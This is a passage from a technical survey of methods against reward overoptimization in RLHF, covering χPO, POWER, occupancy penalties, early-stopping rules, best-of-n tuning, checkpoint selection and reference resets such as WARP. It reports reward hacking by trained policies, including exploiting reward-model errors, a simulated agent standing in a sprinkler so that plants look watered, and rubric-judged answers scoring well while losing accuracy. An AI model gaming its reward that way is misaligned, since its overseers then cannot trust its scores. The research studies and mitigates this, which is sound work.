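The KL penalty works here if β is well chosen, but Huang and colleagues also give a more elaborate construction in which it fails for every β. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, object that in such arguments training can change the model's scores for responses that nobody compared, which gradient updates would not do in so simple a problem. The objection is weaker for neural networks, because training on some responses also changes the scores of others.

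### The chi-squared penalty and χPO

The natural remedy is to penalize coverage itself. The quantity C(π) − 1 is the chi-squared divergence from the reference policy, and Huang and colleagues use half of it, D(π) = (C(π) − 1)/2, as the penalty. It works because, for any β above zero,

ε√C(π) ≤ ½βC(π) + ε²/(2β).

Subtracting βD(π) from the estimated reward therefore covers the possible error, apart from a constant that is the same for every policy. A small β makes this constant large and allows overoptimization, while a large β penalizes good policies too heavily.

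With the chi-squared penalty alone, the optimal policy satisfies

π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) = max{ 0, (r(x, y) − λ(x))/β },

where λ(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. The ratio rises in a straight line with reward, whereas under a KL penalty it rises exponentially. But every response with a reward below λ(x) gets a probability of zero, and its reward can no longer be recovered from the policy. DPO depends on that recovery.

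Huang and colleagues therefore add a KL penalty with the same β. Writing ρ for the ratio π/π_ref, the optimal policy now satisfies

r(x, y) = β(ρ + log ρ) + a term that depends only on x.

The last term cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, just as it does in DPO. The resulting method, χ²-preference optimization (χPO), minimizes

L_χPO(π) = −E[ log σ( clip( βφ(ρ⁺) − βφ(ρ⁻) ) ) ], with φ(ρ) = ρ + log ρ,

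where ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ are the ratios for the preferred and rejected responses, and the clipping keeps the difference within twice the reward range R. DPO uses φ(ρ) = log ρ and no clipping. The extra ρ has a large effect on the optimal policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, no response can become more than 11 times as likely as before, while a KL penalty alone allows a factor of up to 22,000.

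With a suitable β, χPO's shortfall against any chosen target π* is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a constant times

V · e^(2R) · √( C(π*) · log(|Π|/δ) / n ),

where |Π| is the number of policies under consideration and V limits the differences between their implicit rewards. The proof assumes that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, that both responses in every pair came from the reference policy, and that the optimal penalized policy is among those under consideration.

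The bound is more useful for comparing methods than for predicting results, because the factor e^(2R) is about 22,000 when R = 5. The best β also depends on the target's coverage and on the unknown true reward, and Huang and colleagues know of no way to choose it from data. A default β that doesn't depend on the target still gives a guarantee, but with C(π*) in place of its square root. Huang and colleagues also prove that no offline method can have a guarantee that depends only on the target's coverage if preferences need not follow any reward, as when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

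The χPO experiments used the Reddit summarization data and started from a fine-tuned Pythia model with 1 billion parameters. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline, and each result is an average over three runs.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
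| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO tolerates long training and a small β much better than DPO. Part of this advantage is automatic, because at the same β χPO applies DPO's penalty plus another one. At the best setting for each method, the difference of 0.7 points is smaller than the standard errors. The results therefore show that χPO is easier to tune safely, but not that it produces better summaries than well-tuned DPO.

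The penalty may also be awkward to use on long responses. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) proved that a chi-squared term would improve the guarantee for their variant of DPO in the same way, but they noticed that it could make training numerically unstable. This is probably because the ratio for a response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If a policy makes each of 200 tokens 1.3 times as likely, the logarithm of the response's ratio is only about 52, but the ratio itself is about 6 × 10²².

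### Comparisons that come from other models

Developers often train on comparisons of responses that other models wrote, so a policy can stay close to the reference policy without staying close to the data. Rashidinejad and Tian constructed a problem with three responses in which the comparisons cover the best response well and a poor one hardly at all. If the poor response wins its only comparison, DPO trains the policy to favour it at any β, and so does χPO when β is at most 1/3. The policy's shortfall is then above 0.15 at least 10% of the time. This is consistent with χPO's guarantee, which assumes that the reference policy wrote the responses.

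Their tests on Llama-3-8B show a similar pattern. They measured length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, an instruction-following benchmark. When other models wrote the responses in the preference data, χPO scored 11% with a smaller dataset and 13% with a larger one, compared with 19% and 23% for DPO. When the starting model wrote the responses, χPO scored 42% and 44%, and DPO scored 41% and 44%.

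Their own method, POWER, drops the divergence from the reference policy and rewards weighted entropy instead:

H_w(π) = −Σ_y w(y) · π(y | x) · log π(y | x), with w(y) = 1/(length of y).

Entropy is high when a policy spreads its probability over many responses, and the weights keep long responses from dominating the sum. The pessimism comes from a second part of the method, which evaluates each policy under the reward function that gives it the lowest value while still fitting the comparisons. The guarantee depends on how well the dataset covers the target policy, regardless of how far that policy is from the reference.

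POWER scored 30% and 24% with other models' responses and 44% and 47% with the model's own. POWER also divides log-probabilities by length and adds a supervised loss on preferred responses, so the entropy term may not be the cause. SimPO, a variant of DPO, divides by length but has neither the entropy term nor the supervised loss. It scored 25% and 24% with other models' responses.

Pessimism also doesn't help when a good response loses its few comparisons by chance. In a second three-response problem, the starting policy is already the best available, and POWER makes it worse by more than 0.2. Rashidinejad and Tian address this by gradually changing the preference labels during training, so that rarely compared pairs stop changing the policy. This raised all four scores by 2 to 4 points.

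Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, also measure distance from the reward model's training data instead of from the reference policy. They model the next-token distribution of the responses in that data. During reinforcement learning, they lower the estimated value of tokens that fall outside this distribution and leave other values unchanged. The policy can then move far from its starting point as long as it stays within the distribution.

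### Policies that act over many steps

The methods so far treat a whole response as a single action. An agent that takes many actions in an environment also changes the situations it will face later. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) extends the chi-squared penalty to this case by applying it to the occupancy measure, the distribution of situations a policy encounters and actions it takes over time.

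They first define reward hacking. A reward function counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations and actions of some base policy, such as typical human driving. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. This condition is stricter than overoptimization, since a policy can be well past its peak true reward and still be better than the base policy.

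If one measures each gain over the base policy in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [ proxy gain − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) ],

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures. The proof applies Cauchy–Schwarz to the part of the proxy that the true reward does not explain, whose variance is 1 − r². With r = 0.6 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.17, while a proxy gain of 0.7 guarantees nothing.

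The bound gives a training objective with a penalty on √χ². The right penalty strength depends on r, which nobody can measure without the true reward. The bound can also be too conservative, because for every r between 0 and 1, some problems have a better policy but the bound never rises above zero.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that penalizing differences between action probabilities, as standard RLHF does, cannot give such a guarantee over many steps. In their simulation of diabetes treatment, one policy gave slightly less insulin each time to save money. Its action probabilities stayed close to the base policy's, but it pushed glucose far outside the healthy range.

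They estimated the divergence between occupancy measures by training a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. They compared penalties in four simulated environments, using five runs per setting and choosing the best penalty strength for each. The figures are median true rewards, so higher is better.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL, actions | KL, occupancy | χ², occupancy |
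|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

In the glucose environment, nearly all of the improvement came from penalizing occupancy instead of actions, and switching from KL to chi-squared added little. Chi-squared made a large difference only in the tomato environment, a small grid in which standing in a sprinkler makes every plant look watered. On the pandemic task, KL did slightly better than chi-squared when the penalty was based on situations alone.

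For a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time, the two kinds of penalty are the same. In the chatbot experiment, which used a larger reward model as the gold standard, the reference policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. Training with the KL penalty scored 16.81 (standard deviation across runs 0.27), and training with the chi-squared penalty scored 16.94 (0.07). Chi-squared gave more consistent results, but its median score was only slightly higher. All of these comparisons used the true reward to choose the penalty strength, which a developer could not do.

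### Cautious training before online training

Developers may follow offline training with online training, in which the policy generates new responses and a reward model scores them. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that a more cautious offline stage makes the online stage less safe.

They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset of preference pairs, at β values of 0.310, 1.000 and 2.379. They then trained each resulting model on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, to raise the average score from three reward models of 1.7 billion parameters. They used accuracy on the problems as the true reward.

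To measure the damage, they divided the proxy score and the accuracy by their starting values, subtracted the scaled accuracy from the scaled proxy score, and added up the positive differences over the run. The total rose with β, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8. The average disagreement between the three reward models also rose, from 1.80 to 2.03 to 2.09.

This is weak evidence, because three totals would fall in this order by chance one time in six and the paper gives no error bars. The penalty strength in the online stage also scaled with the offline β, so the experiment varied two things at once.

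The measure itself is a bigger problem. The difference was negative for most of the training, so accuracy had risen more than the proxy score relative to their starting values. In the run with the lowest β, the difference reached −3 million. The formula adds a constant of about 0.0000001 to each starting value to avoid dividing by zero, and an accuracy of 36% divided by that constant is about 3 million, so the run probably started from a measured accuracy of zero. If so, any correct answer later made the difference hugely negative, and the total, which ignores negative values, would be low however much the policy exploited the reward models.

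The proposed mechanism doesn't fit the measurements well either. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a high β reduces the variety of the policy's responses and so leads it into regions where the reward models are unreliable. But the three policies had almost identical entropy (0.81 to 0.82), and the derivation in the appendix implies that entropy rises with β. The high-β policy's responses were also closer to the reward models' training data than the low-β policy's.

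Even a sound version of this result would not contradict the theory of pessimism. The theory's guarantees apply to the policy at the end of offline training, judged by the reward that generated the preference labels. They do not cover a second round of optimization for mathematical accuracy, with different reward models and prompts. The first stage also used DPO's KL penalty, which Huang and colleagues consider too weak to count as pessimism. We still don't know whether caution in the first stage helps or harms the second. Finding out would take repeated runs with the same online penalty for every starting policy.

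## Early stopping and limits on how much to optimize

Overoptimization begins only after the true reward has peaked, so a developer can avoid it by optimizing less. But the peak is hard to find because the proxy reward usually keeps rising after it.

### What each limit requires

Developers can limit the KL divergence from the reference policy, the number of training steps, or n in best-of-n sampling.

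A KL limit works best when an earlier run has shown where the true reward peaks. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, policies of two sizes peaked at almost the same divergence, which suggests that a trial run with a small policy could be used to set the limit for a larger one. A limit chosen for best-of-n doesn't apply to PPO, which uses far more KL for the same improvement. The limit also needs revising whenever the reward model changes.

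A limit on training steps is the easiest kind to apply, but it is the hardest to reuse in another run because the learning rate, batch size and any KL penalty all affect how far each step moves the policy. Without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so training for 20% too many steps would overshoot the intended KL by about 44%.

Testing many limits takes little compute with best-of-n, because a developer can score 1,000 responses to a prompt once and use them to estimate the result for every smaller n. But the best n can differ from prompt to prompt, and finding it requires true scores as well as proxy scores.

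### How large a budget the data support

Aouad and colleagues derived a KL budget from the amount of preference data. In their model, the achievable gain scales as √min{log M, K}, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. The ceiling given earlier, s·√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}), is the smaller of two separate bounds, one that depends on K and one that depends on M.

One bound comes from the divergence. The reference policy chooses responses without regard to their rewards, so those rewards are normal with standard deviation s. A standard inequality limits how far a change of distribution can raise an average. For any t above zero,

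t · gain ≤ K + log E_ref[exp(tR)] = K + t²s²/2,

where R is the reward measured from its mean. Setting t = √(2K)/s gives a gain of at most s√(2K).

The other bound comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average at most 2pM of these are candidate answers to a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one has no expected gain. The policy can do no better than choose the best of the compared candidates, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws is at most s√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

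Aouad and colleagues also proved that a policy can come close to this ceiling. If the data compare every pair among √(2M) responses, the gain approaches s√(2 min{K, log(p√(2M))}) for large budgets and datasets. When data are the limiting factor, this gain is within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling. The same result holds when labels have the noise that the Bradley–Terry model assumes.

The recommended budget is about log(pM) nats, but the theory is better at predicting how the budget should grow than at setting its level. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the achievable gain stops rising at 6.7 nats (n of about 2,100) and the ceiling stops rising at 13.3 nats (n of about 1.6 million). If p is 0.01, both figures fall by 4.6 nats, and p is hard to measure because it describes how far comparisons for one prompt help with another.

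Ignoring p, increasing the number of comparisons from 300,000 to 3 million raises the supported KL divergence by only log 10, or about 2.3 nats. The gain rises by about 9%, since √(log 3,000,000 / log 300,000) ≈ 1.09. A developer who collects ten times as much data should therefore loosen the KL limit only slightly.

In Aouad and colleagues' experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, peak gold reward on 128 new prompts grew with √(log M) as predicted, with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99 for all three proxy sizes. With noisy labels, which they tested on the two smaller proxies, R² was about 0.95 to 0.96. The fits were almost as good when they replaced best-of-n with the exponentially reweighted policy that solves the KL-penalized objective.

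These fits describe the peak's height but not the divergence at which it occurs, so they don't directly test the recommended budget. Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons each, so the results may not apply to collecting more comparisons for the same prompts. They also didn't train any policies, and 8,192 samples allow a divergence of at most 9 nats.

### A stopping rule based on geometry

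*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule that requires only a limit on how much the proxy and the true reward can disagree, and no measurements of the true reward during training.

The analysis covers environments with finitely many situations and actions. A policy's occupancy measure has one number for each situation-action pair, so it is a point in a high-dimensional space. A reward function is a vector in the same space, and the policy's expected total reward is the dot product of the two. The possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. Training on the proxy moves the policy through this polytope in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest.

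Moving straight along the proxy's direction also raises the true reward if the angle between the two rewards, measured within the space that the polytope occupies, is below 90°. But when the policy reaches a face of the polytope, it has to turn and move along that face. The new direction still raises the proxy, but it may be more than 90° from the true reward, in which case the true reward falls. With each further turn, the proxy rises more slowly per unit of distance.

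The rule follows from these angles. If the policy is moving at an angle φ to the proxy, then the proxy rises by ‖R‖ cos φ per unit of distance, where ‖R‖ is the rate for moving straight along it. A true reward within θ of the proxy can fall only if φ + θ exceeds 90°, which is the same as cos φ < sin θ. Training should therefore stop as soon as

(proxy gain) / (distance moved) < ‖R‖ · sin θ.

This means stopping when the proxy rises at less than half its maximum rate for θ = 30°, or less than 87% of that rate for θ = 60°.

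No reward function within θ of the proxy falls before the stopping point. If the proxy's rate of increase only declines along the path, the stopping point also gives the highest worst-case true reward on the path.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. Without early stopping, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The rule prevented every such fall, but on average it lost 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It loses this much because it stops as soon as the reward could fall under any reward function within θ, even if it would still rise under most of them.

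The guarantee fails if the true angle is larger than the developer assumed, and the angle would be very hard to bound for a language model. For a chatbot answering a single prompt, cos θ is the correlation between the two rewards over all possible responses, weighted equally, and nearly all of those responses are meaningless strings of tokens. A reward model could therefore match human judgments closely on ordinary answers and still have a large θ, or match them poorly and have a small one.

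### Choosing n and softer kinds of selection

In best-of-n, a larger n makes it more likely that the sample includes a good response, but it also selects more strongly for errors in the reward model. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, quantified this trade-off. Up to a constant, the shortfall against a target policy is at most

R · C · log(R/ε) / n + ε√n,

where R is the maximum reward and, as before, C is the target's coverage coefficient and ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error. The second term reflects the coverage coefficient of best-of-n itself, which is about n/2.

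For illustration, take R = 1, C = 10 and ε = 0.01, and ignore the constant and the logarithm:

| n | Too few good samples | Reward model error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The best n grows as (C/ε)^(2/3), so cutting the error to an eighth quadruples the best n. In practice, the developer knows neither C nor ε. Even with the best n, best-of-n can fall short of the best achievable guarantee, which is about ε√C, or 0.03 in this example.

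Huang and colleagues reach that guarantee with InferenceTimePessimism, which applies the chi-squared penalty to sampling. The algorithm draws n responses and finds the threshold λ at which the average of max{0, (score − λ)/β} equals 1. It then accepts each response in turn with a probability proportional to its own value of this expression, and returns the first one it accepts. The parameter β sets the degree of caution. Since n only affects the amount of computation, drawing more samples can't push the result below the guaranteed level. The algorithm needs roughly R/β samples, while sampling from the KL-penalized policy in the same way can take exp(R/β). At R = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 10 samples compared with 22,000.

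Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on mathematics and chemistry questions, using the small language model Phi-3-Mini and four reward models. With the weakest reward model, best-of-n at n = 8,192 lowered accuracy on school math problems by 5.6%, while InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 0.9%. InferenceTimePessimism had the higher average in 8 of the 12 combinations of task and reward model, but many of the differences were within the margin of error. The comparison also favours InferenceTimePessimism, because they used the best β for each combination but left n at 8,192. A well-chosen n might have closed much of the gap, since in their theory best-of-n is nearly optimal when answers are either right or wrong.

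Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, tune n directly. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, starts from responses that have both proxy and true scores. It converts the proxy scores to percentiles u between 0 and 1, then solves

∫₀¹ r(u) · (1 + n log u) · u^(n−1) du = 0,

where r(u) is the true reward at percentile u. The integral is the rate at which the expected true reward changes with n, so it is zero at the peak.

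The method relies on a theorem that the expected true reward has at most one turning point as n grows. Khalaf and colleagues state it for any bounded true reward, but it is false for some. For example, suppose responses between the 90th and 99.9th percentiles of learned reward have a true reward of 1, as do the top one in a million, and all others have a true reward of 0. The expected true reward then rises from 0.10 at n = 1 to 0.93 at n = 30, falls to 0.01 at n = 10,000 and rises again to almost 1 at n = 10 million. The theorem holds if the true reward rises and then falls only once as the percentile increases.

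HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-n, which draws n responses and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λ · score). At λ = 0 the choice is random, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. In a synthetic test, Khalaf and colleagues made the true reward fall as the proxy score rose among the top 5% of 60,000 responses. When n was about 50 or more, soft best-of-n with the best λ gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. With trained proxies of 44 million parameters, soft best-of-n reached the peak true reward and avoided the later decline. But choosing λ well again required true scores.

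### Choosing a checkpoint

Developers can save the policy at regular intervals during training and keep the checkpoint that does best on a measure other than the training reward. Human comparisons are the most direct measure, but it takes about 2,500 of them to distinguish a 52% win rate from 50% by two standard errors.

A cheaper measure is the score from a second reward model. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) split its comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. It optimized policies against one model and evaluated them with the other. The two scores agreed early in training, but later the held-out model's score fell below the training model's. The paper warned that this test was inconclusive because both models could fail in the same way.

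Shared errors make the held-out score peak too late. In the earlier example, the true gain is d − 0.2d², where d is the square root of the KL divergence, so the true reward peaks at d = 2.5. If the held-out model shares half of the errors behind the decline, it measures a gain of d − 0.1d², which peaks at d = 5, where the true gain has fallen to zero. Two models trained on different halves of one dataset could easily share errors like this, for example if longer answers usually won the comparisons in both halves.

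Evaluating the policy on new prompts with the same reward model gives even less protection. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) proposes choosing checkpoints by the training judge's score on held-out examples. This can reveal a policy that improved only on its training prompts, but the judge can make the same mistakes on the held-out examples.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on rewards from a language-model judge that checked answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria. When the judge was GPT-4o-mini, a weak one, the training reward peaked at or near the last checkpoint, while the score from a panel of three stronger judges peaked midway through training. On HealthBench, an external medical benchmark, the model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

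Using a stronger judge with the same rubric did not solve the problem. When a policy was trained with a strong judge, judges using the rubric preferred it to the original model, but judges without the rubric preferred the original. The trained policy's answers were more complete than the original model's but less accurate, concise and relevant. A developer choosing checkpoints by rubric score would have missed this decline.

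Stopping optimization when the proxy reward levels off can work. In a toy calculation in *Critical-State RL* (2026), the true reward peaks at 0.565. Stopping based on noisy measurements of the true reward gives a true reward of 0.560 at step 9 on average, and stopping based on the proxy gives 0.547 at step 19. The loss is small because the proxy in this example flattens soon after the true reward peaks. In the runs with GPT-4o-mini, the proxy gave no such signal of when to stop.

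Other proposed signals come from the models' internals, such as the gradient norm or an indicator of reward hacking. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used such an indicator to stop a run and got better results than with a KL penalty. Mahmoud and colleagues use the policy's probabilities. They show the policy the rubric, have it write answers, and measure how much less likely it would be to write them without seeing the rubric. In all four of their main runs, this gap reached its minimum within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The method needs no outside judge, but it measures how well the policy has absorbed the rubric, so it is unlikely to detect a decline in qualities that the rubric leaves out.

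## Moving the reference policy and seeking flat optima

Limiting the distance from a fixed reference policy restricts both good and bad changes, so some developers move the reference during training to let the policy keep improving. In theory this only weakens the KL penalty, but in some experiments it has produced much better policies than a weaker penalty did.

### Where a fixed reference stops progress

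The further a policy has moved from its reference, the more each further step adds to the KL penalty, until the added penalty cancels the gain in reward. *WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) shows this for Gemma 7B, an open model from Google. With the fine-tuned model as a fixed reference, the reward model's score levelled off at about −0.62 for β = 0.1 and at −0.46 for β = 0.01. Without a penalty, the score rose quickly, but the KL divergence reached 200 in about 1,000 steps, largely because the policy was exploiting the reward model.

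A fixed reference can also fail when the reward is perfectly accurate. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that policy-gradient training can need exponentially many steps even if the starting model gives a best response at least one time in six. Suppose a policy gives a response worth 0.95 80% of the time, the best response, worth 1, 10% of the time, and a response worth 0 otherwise. If each response has its own adjustable weight, a gradient step raises the common response's weight about five times as much as the best one's, because the size of each change is proportional to the response's probability. The average reward rises, but the best response becomes rarer. In the theorem, it becomes so rare that training almost stops.

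A KL penalty doesn't prevent this. The penalty has to be weak for the policy to get near the maximum reward, and a weak penalty pulls the policy back only after the probability of the best response has fallen almost to zero. Resetting the reference to the latest policy lets the policy reach the maximum over many rounds, even with a strong penalty in each round. For simplified versions of PPO and GRPO with resets, Huang and colleagues prove that how much training is needed depends on how often the starting model gives a best response. These results take the reward as given. If the reward model is wrong, faster optimization may only do damage sooner.

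### Hard resets and moving averages

A hard reset copies the current policy into the reference, which returns the KL divergence to zero. ProRL (2025) uses hard resets in long training runs on tasks with checkable answers, and clears the optimizer's state at each reset. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), such runs stall after a few hundred steps without resets because the accumulated KL dominates the objective. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports periodically updating the reference while training a much larger model, which could take thousands of steps.

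These uses don't show how much the resets contribute. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) reports that performance dropped substantially without resets, but that test also removed the KL penalty.

The gradual alternative is an exponential moving average of the policy's weights θ:

θ_ref ← (1 − μ)θ_ref + μθ.

At μ = 0.01, the reference trails the policy by about 100 steps. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) approximates the gradient of the KL divergence near the reference as F(θ − θ_ref), where F is a matrix that measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to its weights. With a fixed reference, the penalty's pull therefore grows with the distance travelled. With a moving average, a policy that moves steadily by v per step stays about v/μ ahead of its reference, so the pull depends on the policy's speed. The penalty then slows the policy but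 doesn't limit how far it can go.

### The same optimum by another route

The exact solution of the KL-penalized objective shows what hard resets should achieve. Each round multiplies the probability of a response by exp(r/β), apart from a normalizing constant. If every round reaches its optimum, then after i rounds

π_i(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp( i · r(x, y)/β ),

where π_ref is the original reference. This is the optimum of a single run with a penalty of β/i. Five rounds at β = 0.3 should therefore give the same policy as one run at β = 0.06.

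On this account, resets postpone overoptimization but don't prevent it. In the earlier example of a reward model whose scores vary more for wrong answers than for correct ones, one round at β = 0.69 raises the share of correct answers from 50% to 67%. A second round brings it back to 50%, and a third lowers it to 10%.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) compared resetting the reference policy with keeping it fixed on the TL;DR Reddit summarization task. An 8-billion-parameter gold reward model labeled the training comparisons and scored the results. The table gives win rates against the dataset's reference summaries, with resets every 200 steps.

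| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | DPO with a moving reference (TR-DPO) | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets added 8 to 16 points for three of the models and nothing for Qwen 1.5B.

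A weaker penalty did not explain the gains from resets. For Pythia 1B, no fixed β matched the resets. Lowering the penalty to β/i in round i while keeping the original reference should give the same optimum as resetting every round. This schedule did better than a constant β but worse than resets. After 1,200 steps, a run at β = 0.06 and a run with resets at β = 0.3 had similar proxy scores, but the run with resets had a much higher gold score. The formula for π_i gives only the policy that training would reach if every round converged, so the advantage must come from the path that training takes.

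### A moving reference in DPO

*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov et al., 2024) introduced TR-DPO (trust region DPO), which updates the reference policy during DPO training. DPO often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair and shifts it to responses outside the data, which may be poor.

They suggest that a fixed reference makes this hard to reverse. In DPO, a pair's gradient is scaled by σ(−m), where m is β times the difference between the two responses' log-ratios. This factor is 0.5 at the start, when m is zero, and falls to 0.018 when m reaches 4, so the pair then has little influence on training. Copying the policy into the reference returns m to zero and the factor to 0.5.

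The Pythia experiments mostly used either a hard reset every 512 steps or a soft update that moved the reference 60% of the way to the policy at every step. The soft update leaves the reference less than one step behind the policy on average, so it keeps very little of DPO's original restraint on the policy.

In dialogue tests with Pythia 2.8B, GPT-4 rated DPO and TR-DPO similarly at low KL divergence from the starting model. At higher divergence, DPO's quality declined earlier, and changing its β did not close the gap. Direct comparisons on TL;DR were less consistent. With the 6.9-billion-parameter model, TR-DPO with hard resets beat DPO by 49.4% to 41.0%, with the rest ties, but TR-DPO with soft updates lost by 40.0% to 47.8%. With the 12-billion-parameter model, both versions lost narrowly. Each result comes from 500 comparisons, so these margins have a standard error of about 4 points.

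On AlpacaEval 2.0, TR-DPO with hard resets had a higher length-corrected win rate than DPO, at 27.7% versus 18.2% for the base Llama-3-8B and 42.8% versus 40.3% for the instruction-tuned model, although the DPO figures came from another group's runs. Ackermann and colleagues found smaller effects from resets with DPO on TL;DR, ranging from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 1.8. They speculate that resets help GRPO by steering it away from narrow peaks in the reward model's scores, which DPO doesn't face because it has no separate reward model.

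### Averaging policies in WARP

WARP (weight averaged rewarded policies) combines a moving reference with averaging across training runs. Ramé and colleagues had earlier averaged reward models in a similar way. In each round of WARP, they train two policies on the same prompts in different orders, each with a KL penalty towards its own moving average.

WARP then merges the two policies. The vectors of weight changes from the two runs are nearly perpendicular. An ordinary average of two perpendicular vectors of equal length is only 71% as long as either, so it undoes part of the training. WARP instead uses spherical interpolation, which rotates one vector towards the other and preserves its length. The merged policy scored higher than either original, at a slightly higher KL divergence.

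Finally, they move the merged policy back towards the round's starting weights:

θ_new = (1 − η)θ_start + ηθ_merged.

At the usual setting of η = 0.3, the policy keeps 30% of the change in its weights. For small changes, KL grows with the square of the distance between the weights, so about 9% of it remains. If the reward changes roughly in proportion to the weights, about 30% of the reward gain remains. In measurements, KL also fell proportionally more than reward. The next round starts from the resulting policy.

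Over five rounds of WARP, the reward model's score at a given KL divergence improved by diminishing amounts. Side-by-side preference scores against Mixtral, another open model, were 0.13, 0.16, 0.18, 0.16 and 0.17 in successive rounds, where 0 means no preference and 1 means "better" on average. A single run with a moving reference scored 0.07. WARP improved the model, but the later rounds raised the proxy score without a clear gain in preference. Ramé and colleagues trained with the largest reward model available to them, so they had no larger one to use as a gold standard.

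### From flat optima to reward accuracy

Ackermann and colleagues argue that resets work by leading training to flatter optima. At a flat optimum, small changes to the policy's weights barely lower the average proxy score. By contrast, a judge might give a wrong answer full marks only because of its exact formatting, so a small formatting change would lose the marks. If true quality changes gradually between similar responses, a narrow peak like this is probably an error in the reward.

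Their proof treats responses as points in a continuous space. The policy's responses follow a normal distribution with fixed covariance around a mean, and the slope of the proxy reward changes by at most b per unit of distance. Suppose that moving the mean response by up to D lowers the average proxy reward by at most h, as it would at a flat optimum. The slope of the proxy at the mean is then at most

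G = h/D + bD/2 + b · E‖Z‖,

where Z is a response's random deviation from the mean. Now call a pair of responses sharp if they lie within δ of each other but their proxy rewards differ by more than K. A sharp pair needs at least one response further than (K/δ − G)/b from the mean, so a lower G makes such pairs less likely.

The second half of the proof assumes that the true reward changes by at most L per unit of distance. Two responses within δ of each other then differ by at most Lδ in true reward. If K is larger than that, the proxy is too confident about every sharp pair, and its Bradley–Terry loss exceeds the true reward's loss by at least

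2 · [ σ(K) − σ(Lδ) ]² · P(sharp pair).

For example, if K = 3, Lδ = 0.5 and a tenth of the policy's pairs are sharp, the extra loss is at least 0.022.

These assumptions fit text poorly. Changing one digit can turn a correct answer into a wrong one, so the true reward is smooth only if the distance between texts reflects meaning rather than spelling. Even then, Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may fail for reasoning tasks.

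The bound also works in only one direction, since sharp pairs imply an inaccurate proxy, but a proxy without them can still be inaccurate. For example, a reward model that slightly overrates every extra sentence could have a broad, flat optimum at answers that are far too long. Ackermann and colleagues warn that seeking flatness could cause reward hacking if the proxy has flat but wrong optima, though they did not observe this.

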